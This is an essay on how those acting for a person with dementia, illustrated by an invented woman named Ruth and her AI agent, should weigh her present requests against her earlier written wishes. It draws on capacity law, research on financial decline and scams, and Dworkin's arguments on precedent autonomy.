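# When an Impaired Person's Present Requests Contradict Their Earlier Settled Wishes

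## When a person asks for what they once would have refused

People who act for others, such as attorneys, bankers, lawyers and family carers, sometimes receive a request that the same person would once have refused. The person may have dementia, or someone may be deceiving or pressuring them, and the request may contradict a wish they held for years and put in writing. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this conflict since the 1980s, mostly in medicine, where it concerns advance directives, documents in which patients set out how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide. The conflict arises just as readily over money, houses and small daily pleasures. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, a study of people with dementia and their family caregivers, found that relatives often had difficulty choosing between the person's established preferences and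 their present wishes.

Ruth is an invented example. At 74, in good health, she set up an AI agent to handle her payments and paperwork, and gave it three written instructions: never pay strangers who telephone, leave the house to my daughters, and live frugally. She is now 81 and has dementia. This month she told the agent to send $18,000 to an "investigator" who called her, and asked it to draft a will in favour of a neighbour she has come to depend on. She also wants to spend $400 a month on taxi outings, which she enjoys but would once have scorned.

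Ruth is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone acts. The agent is whoever has authority to act for her, such as an attorney, a banker, a lawyer or, as here, an AI system. An AI system cannot hold every kind of authority. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs impaired decision-making in England and Wales, only an individual or a trust corporation can hold a lasting power of attorney over someone's property, a power that continues after the principal loses the ability to decide. An earlier settled wish is a stable wish that the principal formed and expressed while able to decide, as Ruth did in writing at 74. Her present request is what she asks for at 81.

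Each request goes against one of the written instructions, but the causes differ, and what the agent should do depends a good deal on the cause.

### A false belief

Ruth wants to send the $18,000 because she believes the caller is an investigator. Her aims may not have changed. At 74 she wanted to keep her savings and stay out of trouble, and at 81 she may want to pay for the same reasons. If she knew who the caller was, she would refuse, and her present request would no longer conflict with her earlier wish.

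People without dementia can be deceived in the same way. WUSF's *Banks are becoming bulwarks against scams for vulnerable seniors*, a report by KFF Health News, describes a 76-year-old retiree in Rhode Island who took a call from a man posing as an officer investigating drug trafficking and money laundering. He showed her a badge, a photo ID and an article about the case, and told her she could hire an expensive defence lawyer or cooperate. She believed she would otherwise face arrest. On his instructions, she tried to move about $250,000 out of her investment account, and told her financial adviser that the family meant to buy real estate. When that failed, she went to her bank to borrow $70,000 in cash against her home. Staff at the two firms stopped the transactions. Nothing in the report suggests she had dementia, and she later said the story made no sense once she thought about it.

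Her cover story poses a problem for any agent, because the adviser heard an ordinary request to fund a house purchase and could not see the false belief behind it.

Deception weakens the usual reason for deferring to people about their own money. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) wrote that competent adults are free to make poor investments, provided that others do not deceive them or withhold information. An agent who holds back Ruth's payment and tells her the truth about the caller is therefore not setting its own values above hers. Dementia makes this harder because Ruth may listen to a warning about telephone fraud, repeat it accurately, and still be sure that her investigator is real.

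### An overborne will

The main question in the neighbour's case is whose choice the agent would be carrying out, and the will as a document is secondary. Ruth may know who her daughters are, roughly what the house is worth and what the new will would do, yet still not be choosing freely. Undue influence is pressure or abuse of trust that replaces a person's own choice with another's, and a neighbour who brings Ruth's meals and could stop bringing them is well placed to exert it.

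Dependence on a carer is by itself little proof of exploitation, since people have always left property to those who looked after them. Ruth may have good reasons to be grateful to the neighbour and disappointed in her daughters. From outside, affection and exploitation can look the same. In an interview with CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, a researcher on dementia and money gave the example of someone who calls the bank to say they have married a wonderful person they met at the supermarket, and adds the new spouse to every account. If the spouse then empties the accounts, the money does not come back. But someone who had married happily late in life would make the same call. Courts have their own tests for wills made in such circumstances, but an agent who receives Ruth's request has to form a view long before a court does.

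Deception and pressure also occur together. The Rhode Island caller began with a lie and used fear to sustain it, ringing the woman every morning to ask where she was going and warning her that his team would be watching. Ruth's neighbour might begin with kindness and then add a lie, for instance that the daughters plan to put Ruth in a home. Two checks help distinguish deception from pressure. The first is whether Ruth still makes the request after someone she trusts has given her the facts. If she doesn't, the request rested on a false belief. The second is whether she still makes it after some days away from the person who would gain. If she drops it only then, it probably came from someone else. Neither check is conclusive, because Ruth may forget the facts overnight, and pressure may still affect her after the neighbour has left.

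### A changed value

The taxi outings pass both checks. Nobody is lying to Ruth about them or pushing her into the car, and she knows roughly what a trip costs. She no longer minds spending money on a drive to the coast. The amount of money doesn't distinguish this request from the first one either, since at $400 a month the outings will cost $18,000 over three years and nine months.

*Before, Behind and Beyond*, a study of life stories and identity in dementia care, describes a lifelong teetotaller with advancing dementia who began to ask for alcohol. The care home staff eventually served him, taking his present preference to be a valid expression of who he was, even though it appeared to contradict his own values.

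Observers can easily mistake a changed value for a symptom. *Real World Financial Mismanagement in Alzheimer's Disease* (2024) asked caregivers whether a person with dementia had made financial mistakes in the past year, and had them sort the mistakes into three groups: too trusting or gullible, wasteful or careless, and trouble with memory. Ruth's payment to the investigator fits the first group well. A caregiver might well put the taxis in the second, but only after deciding they were a mistake, which is the point in dispute.

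People disagree about whether a value that arrived with a disease belongs to the person. *The problem of value change* attributes to Jongsma the argument that people with dementia do not choose what they forget, so a change in preference caused by the disease should not override their advance directive. The paper responds that hardly anyone chooses their values from scratch. People take them from parents, schooling and chance meetings, and others respect those values because the person affirms them. On that view, Ruth's new taste for outings has about the same standing as the thrift she may have learned from her mother.

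### A change of mind with capacity

Suppose Ruth is 76 and well. A friend has died with her savings unspent, and Ruth tells the agent to remove the instruction about frugality because she intends to travel. This request contradicts her written wish as directly as the other three do, but here the later wish prevails. The instruction bound the agent only because it was Ruth's own decision about her own life, so she can replace it with another such decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person may revoke a lasting power of attorney at any time while they have capacity to do so. Even Dworkin, who defends precedent autonomy (the claimed right of past competent decisions to govern after competence is lost), makes an exception for someone who changed their mind while still in charge of their own life.

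The fourth case therefore depends on capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time of making it. The Act breaks this down into four abilities. The person must be able to:

- understand the information relevant to the decision, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way;
- retain that information, if only for a short period;
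- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means.

A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do one of these things. Being fooled is not such an impairment or disturbance, so the Rhode Island woman would very likely have kept her capacity throughout. Every adult is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise decision alone does not show otherwise.

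A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, and a diagnosis does not settle which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, which deals with medical decisions, gives the example of a patient whose medicine makes them drowsy but who can decide perfectly well between doses. It also describes people with moderate dementia who become more disoriented in an unfamiliar place or in front of a stranger. Ruth may be able to decide about a taxi on a quiet morning at home but not about the house that evening. The underlying abilities come in degrees, but the judgment about any one decision is still yes or no, because somebody has to have the final say.

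Most writers on medical capacity also require appreciation, meaning that the person must believe that the facts apply to them. This requirement bears closely on the $18,000. The encyclopedia gives the example of an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what the surgeons have told her but still talks about what she will do when her feet have healed. If Ruth can recite the warning about fraud and still trusts her investigator, she may be failing in the same way. But the woman in Rhode Island was also quite sure, and Ruth may be no more impaired than she was.

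All this makes it difficult to say whether the taxi outings are a symptom or an ordinary change of mind that came after a diagnosis. Dworkin thought the right to autonomy depends on a general capacity to direct one's life by a coherent set of values, so he did not think a test of a single decision could answer this. On his account, choices that break radically with a person's former values may be a sign that this capacity has gone. English law assesses the particular decision and allows for surprising choices. Ruth's break with her frugal past may therefore count against her on Dworkin's account, but under the Act it would not by itself prove that she lacks capacity.

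### Deciding for someone who cannot decide

When a person lacks capacity for a decision, someone else has to make it, and the law offers two main standards. Substituted judgment means deciding as the person would have decided if able. Best interests means deciding by what is best for the person overall, with their wishes as one consideration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox order in medical cases is to honor an advance directive if there is one, then use substituted judgment, and turn to best interests only when too little is known of the person's earlier values. In England, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, decision-makers must balance all the relevant circumstances, including past and present wishes, rather than apply substituted judgment. No factor ranks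 above another, but a considered written statement is still likely to carry particular weight.

Under substituted judgment, the agent must decide as Ruth would have wanted in her actual circumstances, which may mean departing from the record. If she lived frugally for fear of running out of money, and at 81 has more than she can use, Ruth at 74 might well have told the agent to book the taxis. If she thought that spending on oneself was shameful, she would not have. The words "live frugally" fit either reason. A best-interests decision would give weight to her enjoyment, her lifelong thrift and whether the money will last.

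### Two simple rules

An agent that wanted to avoid all these judgements could adopt one of two rules: obey the latest order, or obey the recorded wish.

| Case | Result of obeying the latest order | Result of obeying the recorded wish |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 for the "investigator" (false belief) | Ruth loses the money | The agent refuses, as Ruth would if she knew the truth |
| Will in favour of the neighbour (overborne will, if the neighbour has pressed her) | The neighbour's choice replaces Ruth's | The daughters get the house, even if Ruth's gratitude is real |
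| Taxi outings (changed value) | Ruth has her outings | Ruth stays at home for the sake of a wish she no longer holds |
| Travel at 76 (change of mind with capacity) | Ruth's decision stands | The agent holds Ruth to a decision she has withdrawn |

The rule of obeying the latest order has merits. Agents ordinarily work that way, and it stops them from passing off their own disapproval as concern. That worry is reasonable, since doctors used to treat a patient's refusal of recommended treatment as proof that the patient could not decide. But the rule also gives control of Ruth's money to whoever spoke to her last.

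Following the recorded wish keeps such people out and is predictable, but records cover less than they seem to. Dworkin held that a past decision binds only if the person actually contemplated the circumstances they are now in, and that a guess from their habits is not enough. "Never pay strangers who telephone" meets that condition exactly, but "Live frugally" hardly does, because Ruth was not thinking about dementia when she wrote it. Even people who do think about dementia may picture it wrongly. The study of advance care planning found that negative images of the condition often shaped wishes about future care, and that these images may not match how people with advanced dementia experience their own lives. The American Bar Foundation's *Balancing Past vs Future Values in Decision-Making* (2020) notes more generally that people predict their future feelings badly and can lock themselves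 into commitments they will not welcome.

The obvious repair, obeying Ruth's latest order while she has capacity and the record once she lacks it, works for the travel at 76 but fails elsewhere. A capable person can be deceived, as in Rhode Island, or give way to a neighbour, and anyone following the repaired rule would still send the money and draft the will. If Ruth lacks capacity to decide about the taxis, they would also keep her indoors because of two words she wrote seven years earlier. The rule also depends heavily on a finding about capacity that may be wrong. Treating someone who cannot decide as though she could leaves her unprotected, and the opposite error takes away her power to direct her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on capacity counts both as moral failures.

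## What dementia, deception and pressure change in a person

Anyone assessing Ruth's requests has to decide how much her diagnosis explains. Researchers have measured how early money management fails in dementia, how often older people believe a stranger who lies to them, and how consistently people with dementia state what they care about. Most of these studies compare large groups, and many of the differences are small.

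### The abilities behind a financial decision

To refuse the "investigator", Ruth would need several abilities at once. She would have to remember her rule about strangers who telephone, and whether she has already paid this one. She would have to work out how much money she has left after spending $18,000, and judge how likely it is that the man is lying. She would also have to notice that he is in more of a hurry than a real official would be.

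Dementia damages these abilities at different times. *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier research that memory for specific events, general knowledge and executive function (planning, problem solving and control of emotion) tend to decline early, while working memory and processing speed decline later. Some studies detected falling test scores more than ten years before a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The order of decline suggests that Ruth might still subtract $18,000 from her savings correctly when she can no longer remember paying the electricity bill or plan a month's spending. A visitor who relied on her arithmetic would then overestimate her ability to manage money.

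How well people with dementia judge whom to trust depends a good deal on the type of dementia. In *Inappropriate trusting behaviour in dementia* (Chokesuwattanaskul, Penn and colleagues, 2024), the caregivers of 107 patients reported whether the patient had become more gullible or incautious than ten years earlier. They reported this change in only 24% of the patients with Alzheimer's disease. The share was higher in frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases that often affect social behaviour early. It was 44% for the type that mainly changes behaviour and 55% for a type that erodes the meaning of words. The groups were small, with only 34 Alzheimer's patients, and a caregiver who has just discovered a scam may reinterpret earlier behaviour as gullible.

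People who are losing these abilities often do not know it. In *Episodic Memory Impairment Mediates the Loss of Awareness in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Gagliardi and Vannini (2022) studied 895 people, from the clinically normal to those with dementia. They linked loss of awareness to failing memory in people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia. The link makes sense, since someone who forgets her mistakes has no reason to revise her opinion of herself. Awareness varies among people with dementia (Alexander, Martyr and Clare, 2022, *Changes in awareness of condition in people with mild‐to‐moderate dementia*), so an agent should not assume that Ruth has none. According to research cited in *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2020), 80% of those who handle the money in a couple keep doing so after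 a decline consistent with dementia.

### Missed payments before a diagnosis

Nicholas and colleagues studied how early financial trouble from dementia shows up in people's accounts. They linked US credit records from 1999 to 2018 with claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. They restricted the sample to 81,364 people who lived alone, so that no healthy spouse could take over the bills and hide the problem. Of these, 27,302 had a dementia diagnosis during that period.

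Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of this group had a payment at least 30 days overdue, compared with 7.3% of similar people who were never diagnosed. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from 0.07 to 0.70 percentage points, so the true difference may have been close to zero. In the quarter after diagnosis, the rates were 7.9% and 6.9%. Low credit scores became more common about two and a half years before diagnosis.

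The researchers also checked whether illness in general could explain the pattern. People who later developed arthritis or glaucoma, or broke a hip, showed no rise in missed payments beforehand, and people who had a heart attack showed one only in the preceding year. The dementia gap appears only after statistical adjustment for age, health and other differences. Without it, both groups missed payments at the same average rate, 7.8%. Quarterly estimates from the Federal Reserve (2020) show the gap reaching 1.4 points three quarters after diagnosis and narrowing to 0.7 points three years later. Help from relatives after a diagnosis may account for some of that recovery.

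Gresenz and colleagues, from Georgetown University and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the same question in 2.4 million people, 477,324 of whom were diagnosed with dementia. They included couples, matched records by Social Security number, and compared each person with their own earlier record and with people who were never diagnosed. Six years before diagnosis, 7.6% of those later diagnosed were behind on a payment. The table gives the estimated effect of the disease at later points.

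| Time relative to diagnosis | Rise in the chance of an overdue payment |
|---|---|
| 3 years before | 0.69 percentage points |
| 2 years before | 1.0 point |
| Final year before | 1.5 to 2.2 points |
| First 6 months after | 3.1 points |

Credit card trouble began about six years before diagnosis and mortgage trouble about three, which fits a pattern of people first managing everyday finances less well and later running short of money. Living with someone else protected people only partly. Two years before diagnosis, the disease raised the chance of an overdue payment by 1.97 percentage points among Black people and 0.6 percentage points among White people. The researchers attributed part of that difference to later diagnosis among Black people, since people diagnosed later are more ill at any given interval before diagnosis.

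Their estimated effects for people living alone were also much larger than the earlier ones. For overdue payments a year before diagnosis, the effect was 2.8 times as large. They attribute the difference to the earlier method of matching records, which relied on details such as birth date and neighbourhood. A wrong match attaches one person's diagnosis to another person's bills, which tends to shrink the measured difference between the groups.

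Both studies cover only what lenders record. West Hawaii Today's *Alzheimer's takes a financial toll long before diagnosis, study finds* gives the New York team's estimate that undiagnosed memory disorders will cause roughly 600,000 overdue payments over the next decade, which leaves out most other kinds of financial harm. A credit record would not show Ruth's payment to the investigator if she sent it from savings. An overdue bill also reveals nothing about her values, since someone who forgets the gas bill for two months presumably still wants the house heated.

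### Believing a stranger

Being easy to fool may be an early sign of disease. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes a study that Patricia Boyle's group there published in 2019. The group asked 935 older people without dementia five questions about matters such as their willingness to listen to sales pitches and consider risky investments. Over about six years, 152 people developed Alzheimer's dementia and 255 developed mild cognitive impairment. Those with low scam awareness at the start had twice the risk of those with high awareness. Autopsies of the 264 participants who died during the study found more Alzheimer's-related changes in the brains of people who had shown less scam awareness.

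A questionnaire about telemarketers is an indirect measure of vulnerability to fraud. 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* noted that, at the time, nobody had checked whether the scores were associated with real victimisation. The researchers had also excluded more than half of the people initially eligible, and most of those who remained were White.

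In a larger follow-up, *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease* (2025), Boyle, Wang and colleagues followed 1,092 people without dementia for an average of five years, during which 188 developed Alzheimer's dementia. Each extra point on the scam score, which runs from 1 to 7, was associated with a diagnosis at an age about 4% younger (a coefficient of −0.039 in a model of the logarithm of age at diagnosis). The model estimated an average age at diagnosis of 90.9 for high scorers (3.6, the 90th percentile) and 98.2 for low scorers (1.6, the 10th percentile). Among the 770 people with fully intact cognition at the start, the gap was nearly as wide, with average ages of 93.6 and 100.2.

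Those ages are projections from a model, and most participants had no dementia when the follow-up ended. The result still matters for how an agent should think about people who pass memory tests. Boyle and colleagues suggest that resisting a scam takes a combination of skills, including detecting deceit and controlling emotion under pressure, and that early brain changes can weaken this combination before any single test detects them. Brain scans offer some support for this. *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age* (Han, 2024) found that, among 97 older adults without significant impairment, those with a thinner entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, felt more financially vulnerable.

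*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the Rush group staged a scam to see how older people would respond. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people, with an average age of 85.6, by letter, phone and, where possible, email. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing but did not know about this experiment. The fake agency told them about unusual activity on a file connected with their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and a live agent asked them to confirm their details.

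Most people (441) never answered or called back. Of the 203 who spoke to the agent, 97 were sceptical and 106 engaged without scepticism. Those 106 made up 16.4% of the whole sample and just over half of the people the agent reached. Nearly three quarters of them gave away personal information, and close to 5% of the full sample supplied the last four digits of their Social Security number. The study measured engagement without scepticism, which is a less serious failing than sending money. The researchers also thought their estimate was low, because a real fraudster would use a real agency's name.

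Dementia made a difference in this experiment, but it explains few of the cases. Of the people who spoke to the agent, 15 of the 19 with dementia (79%) engaged without scepticism, compared with 91 of the 184 without it (49%). The 79% is only a rough guide because the dementia group is very small. Far more people without dementia took part, so they made up 91 of the 106 who engaged without scepticism. Those 106 people also had the worst scores on the scam questionnaire, which gave the scale some of the validation it had lacked in 2019.

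### How a scammer or a carer gets compliance

A scammer has to make the victim act before checking, and then keep the victim away from anyone who would recognise the fraud. The letters in the Rush experiment did the first of these in a few lines. They said the agency had already tried several times to reach the recipient about a possible breach, and required the recipient to confirm their account through a phone number or website the agency supplied. A worried person who rings that number feels that she is checking the claim, but she is only asking the people who made it. Of the 17 participants who called, 12 engaged without scepticism, a higher rate than among those who only answered a call.

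Urgency works because checking takes time. Ruth might need a day to look up the investigator's supposed office in the directory, ring her daughter, or wonder why the police want $18,000. A caller who sets a noon deadline takes that time away. Her fear also helps him, because it makes it harder for her to weigh anything except the threat.

Secrecy keeps a victim from talking to people who could correct her. A fake criminal investigation gives her a reason to stay silent, and if she believes in it, she may lie to her bank or adviser in good faith, as the Rhode Island woman did. Daily calls like the ones that woman received then keep the victim believing the caller's story.

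Loneliness probably makes this easier, though having many acquaintances may not help much. *Social Network Size, Social Fulfillment, and Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults* (Noriega-Makarskyy, Upal and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 115 people aged 50 or over about how many social roles they had, how well their relationships supported them and how financially vulnerable they felt. Han, whose laboratory ran the study, reports that people with shallower relationships felt more vulnerable, but that vulnerability was not linked to how many relationships they had. Ruth might see a dozen people in a week and have nobody she would tell about the investigator. However, the study measured everything at one time, so it can't show which came first, and people who have been cheated may withdraw from friends afterwards.

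A neighbour who brings meals can put pressure on someone without setting a deadline or posing as an official. People tend to repay favours, and scammers rely on this too. According to *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, a 2023 review, reciprocation was the most common principle of persuasion in a recent analysis of spam emails. Ruth's neighbour does her real favours every day, and if Ruth can no longer cook or shop, she would lose a great deal without them. The neighbour may only have to mention how tired she is, or how little the daughters visit, and Ruth could offer her the house without being asked. An outsider would find no threat in the conversation, and the neighbour might sincerely believe she had made none.

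### Why victims defend the request

Challenging a victim often makes her more insistent. If Ruth believes the caller is an investigator, she will think a bank clerk who questions the payment is interfering with the police. The caller may well have told her to expect this, in which case each new warning will seem to confirm the caller's story.

Earlier payments make it harder to stop paying. The psychologist Robert Cialdini described commitment, the tendency to keep acting in line with a position one has already taken. Suppose Ruth has sent the caller $2,000. To refuse the next payment, she would have to accept that the money is gone and that she was fooled, whereas paying again lets her keep hoping otherwise.

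Yu and colleagues also note that older people may deny being victims because they are ashamed, or because they worry that others will doubt their minds and take away their independence. Ruth has good reason to worry, since a daughter who learns of the payment may ask to take over her accounts. Her fear about the neighbour is more immediate, because if she says she felt pressured, she may have to find someone else to bring dinner tonight.

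Dementia can produce the same stubbornness without any of these motives. Ruth may forget the warning between one call and the next, or remember it but not see that it applies to her. An agent cannot tell from her insistence alone whether it comes from the caller's preparation, embarrassment, fear of losing help, or memory loss.

### What the loss figures leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded nearly $5 billion in losses among people aged 60 and over for 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, uses a different set of complaints. Yu and colleagues report that older adults filed close to half a million fraud reports with it in 2022 and put their losses at more than $1.5 billion.

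Both totals depend on people knowing that someone has cheated them and being willing to report it. The 106 participants who believed the Retirement Protection Task Force was real would not have known there was anything to report. Estimates that try to include victims who don't report are therefore much higher. Yu and colleagues cite one from AARP, the American organisation for older people, that strangers alone take over $8 billion a year from older adults.

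Neighbours and relatives are largely missing from the complaint figures, because few people report a carer to the FBI's internet crime centre. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $28.3 billion a year for financial exploitation of every kind. That figure also comes from AARP, which attributes most of it to people the victims knew. On those numbers, people in the position of Ruth's neighbour are a bigger danger to older people's savings than people in the position of her investigator. But losses to neighbours and relatives are much harder to count, because no one can say how many of the gifts were freely given.

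Leguizamon and colleagues also looked at answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of people over 50. The share of respondents who said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The survey did not define fraud, so some may have counted failed attempts. None of these figures shows how many victims had dementia.

### What stays the same

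Research on everyday preferences gives an agent little reason to dismiss Ruth's stated wishes as meaningless, even if the agent concludes that her memory and judgement are failing. Lynn Feinberg and Carol Whitlatch interviewed 51 people with cognitive impairment, along with their family caregivers, for *Are Persons with Cognitive Impairment Able to State Consistent Choices?* (2001). Those with impairment scored between 13 and 26 on a common 30-point test of cognition, a range that covers mild to moderate impairment. They answered consistently about their preferences, their choices and their own part in decisions about daily life, and gave accurate facts about themselves.

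Consistency of this kind is useful evidence for the taxi outings. If Ruth says on Monday and again on Friday that she loves the coast road, an agent can reasonably treat the wish as hers and not as a passing confusion. But the study cannot show that values survive from earlier life, because people who give the same answer twice during their illness may have given a different one before it. False beliefs can also be as consistent as tastes, and Ruth may say every day for a month that the investigator is genuine.

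Relatives can describe how she used to be, but they can be wrong about what matters to her. Reamy, Whitlatch and colleagues (2011) asked people with mild to moderate dementia how important values such as autonomy and safety were to them, and asked their family caregivers how they thought the person would answer. The caregivers tended to underestimate how important these values were to the person.

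Relatives also see some changes as more important to a person's identity than others. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 family members of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. They asked how much the patient's abilities and traits had changed, and whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. Changes in moral character most strongly predicted a relative's sense that the patient had become someone else. Memory loss had no measurable effect after accounting for other changes. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which can make a kind person callous, reported the greatest loss of identity.

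So when a daughter says "Mum isn't herself any more", she is probably reacting more to a change in how Ruth treats people than to her forgetfulness. Her remark can help an agent, because sudden coldness towards old friends may be worth a doctor's attention. But her impression is partly a moral judgment. If she thinks thrift is a virtue, she could see spending $400 a month on taxis as a change in who her mother is, while another daughter would see an old woman enjoying herself. The survey measured what relatives perceive. It cannot settle the philosophical questions of whether Ruth is the same person and whether others should follow the values she has left.

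### From group findings to one request

Suppose an agent knows only that an American over 70 has an overdue bill. Nicholas and colleagues put the share of that age group with dementia at about 14.7%. Taking their rates of missed payments in the quarter after diagnosis, 7.9% with dementia and 6.9% without, the probability that this person has dementia becomes

(0.147 × 0.079) / (0.147 × 0.079 + 0.853 × 0.069) ≈ 0.165.

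The overdue bill raises the estimated probability of dementia from 14.7% to 16.5%. The larger effect that Gresenz and colleagues found in the six months after diagnosis would raise it to about 19.5%. The calculation is rough because it applies rates from particular samples to everyone over 70, but no reasonable correction would make one late payment proof of dementia. A run of late payments from someone who had paid on time for forty years would be stronger evidence, because the agent would be comparing her with her own past behavior.

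Screening questions do only a little better. Leguizamon and colleagues tested a six-question scale of financial vulnerability on 304 people, with an average age of 62, and asked them about fraud four years later. Of the 96 who had scored highest, 12, or one in eight, reported having been victims. These figures are uncertain because only 19 people in the whole sample reported fraud. Boyle and colleagues also accept that their scam scale may not be the best way to predict impairment in an individual. Boyle told the Associated Press (2019) that older people who start making financial mistakes may need help but will not necessarily develop dementia.

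An agent can often learn more from the request than from the person's medical history. Ruth's $18,000 is going to a stranger who rang her and says he is an investigator, which would be just as alarming if she were 45 and healthy. Her diagnosis matters mainly because she may be less able to use or remember a warning. In the case of the will, an Alzheimer's diagnosis does not establish that she has misjudged her neighbour. The agent would have to find out who first suggested the change and what Ruth thinks would happen if she said no. The agent can ask her about the taxis on several days and see whether she comes home pleased.

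## Arguments for following the earlier wishes

An agent might be convinced that Ruth means what she asks for and still think her written instructions should prevail. Dworkin set out the best-known defence of that position in his 1986 article and developed it in *Life's Dominion* (1993), a book about abortion and euthanasia.

Dworkin starts from two ways of seeing someone like Ruth. Others can see her as a demented person and attend to what she wants and needs now, or as a person who has become demented, whose illness is one part of a much longer life. The choice affects what counts as good for her. Dworkin imagines a patient who wants care that would make his remaining time more pleasant but would also make him a serious burden to his family. If people lead better lives when they are not a burden to others, this care might make his life as a whole worse.

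### Why anyone's choices deserve respect

Whether Ruth's old instructions bind anyone depends on why others should respect a person's decisions at all, including foolish ones. Dworkin compares two answers.

The evidentiary view is that people generally know their own interests better than anyone else does. An outsider who thinks someone is making a mistake is usually wrong, so people do better in the long run if others leave them alone. This reason no longer applies once a person loses competence. Someone who can no longer follow an argument is unlikely to know better than a doctor what is good for her, and her wishes may change from one lucid spell to the next. The view also gives little support to her earlier instructions, because people are bad at judging what will suit them in circumstances they have never experienced.

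Dworkin rejects the view that autonomy exists to protect the chooser's welfare, because people also have a right to make choices that they themselves consider bad for them. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke, yet others let them continue. A patient may refuse treatment he knows he needs so that someone else can have it.

Ronald Dworkin prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy makes people responsible for shaping their lives by their own character and convictions. Their choices don't have to be consistent; a man can be fanatical about his health and still smoke. But he needs a general capacity to direct his life by values he recognises as his own, and the right to autonomy protects that capacity even if he wastes it.

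On this view, the right to autonomy protects a capacity that a person with serious dementia has lost, so it does not require others to obey her present choices. She still has a right to beneficence, meaning that others must decide in her best interests, and her preferences may affect what those are. If opposing her would make her very agitated, for example, giving way may do her less harm. Her earlier instructions have a stronger claim, because she had the capacity when she gave them. Someone who writes down how others should treat her if she develops dementia is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led. She cannot control her whole life unless others follow that decision in its last years.

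Dworkin applies this argument to money as well as medicine. In one of his examples, a person directs in a living will that their property go to charity rather than pay for their care.

*Advance decisions in dementia* argues that an integrity-based account of autonomy does not require respect for advance instructions. This has some force, because a woman who has lived by her own values for more than seventy years has already achieved most of what the integrity view prizes, and a few years of taxi rides would hardly undo it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on advance directives similarly argues that a period of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story. Dworkin could answer that the person living the life should judge how much damage it would do. Some people refuse treatment in advance because they think a long decline would compromise the character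 of their whole life. That answer is convincing for people who felt strongly about the matter, but much less so for those who barely thought about it.

### The Witness who asks for blood

Someone could accept the integrity view and still think that autonomy protects only what a person wants now. Dworkin replies with the case of a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions. The man has signed a formal document telling doctors not to give him blood, even if he asks for it out of weakness. He later needs a transfusion to survive and pleads for one. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him.

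That verdict has two possible explanations. Perhaps autonomy protects only present wishes, and a signed document is just evidence of what the signer still wants. The plea would then be better evidence and would override the document. Or perhaps the Witness is still in charge of his life and has made a new decision, which cancels the old one. Both explanations lead to the same result here, so Dworkin changes the case to separate them.

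In the new version, the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged the Witness, and he now demands blood. If he gets it, he will recover his senses and be appalled, because he believes the treatment is much worse for him than dying. Dworkin believes that giving him blood would violate his autonomy, because he lacks the capacity that would let his present wish cancel his earlier decision. If autonomy protected only present wishes, the doctors could give him blood without violating it.

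To meet the possible objection that the man's later regret explains this verdict and his derangement is irrelevant, Dworkin adds a version in which the Witness is competent when he pleads for blood, though everyone is confident that he will be appalled the next day. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood in this case, despite the regret they expect.

| The Witness when he asks for blood | Do others expect him to regret it? | What respect for his autonomy requires, according to Dworkin |
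|---|---|---|
| Competent | Not specified | Giving the transfusion |
| Temporarily deranged | Yes | Withholding it |
| Competent | Yes | Giving the transfusion |

In the last two versions of the Jehovah's Witness case, the man makes the same request and will feel the same regret, so only his capacity can explain the different verdicts. Dworkin concludes that a person's past competent decisions can bind others even when they conflict with what the person now wants.

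Dworkin's argument persuades only people who share his verdicts. It also relies on the Witness recovering, whereas Ruth won't. While the Witness is deranged, his faith is arguably still his, because it will be there when his mind clears. That reasoning doesn't apply to Ruth's thrift if dementia has removed it for good. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respect for autonomy requires honouring only desires that belong to the person at present. Someone who holds that view could agree with Dworkin about the Witness but disagree about permanent dementia.

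### Margo and two kinds of interest

Dworkin's main example of permanent dementia is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, who described her case, saw her reading a mystery novel in seemingly random order. She did not appear to remember people's names, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. As Porteri (2018) recounts in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, Dworkin imagined that Margo, while fully competent, had signed a document directing that if she developed Alzheimer's, doctors should not treat her for any other serious disease, or should even kill her. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) quotes him describing her dementia as "serious and permanent", which makes her condition considerably worse than Ruth's seems to be.

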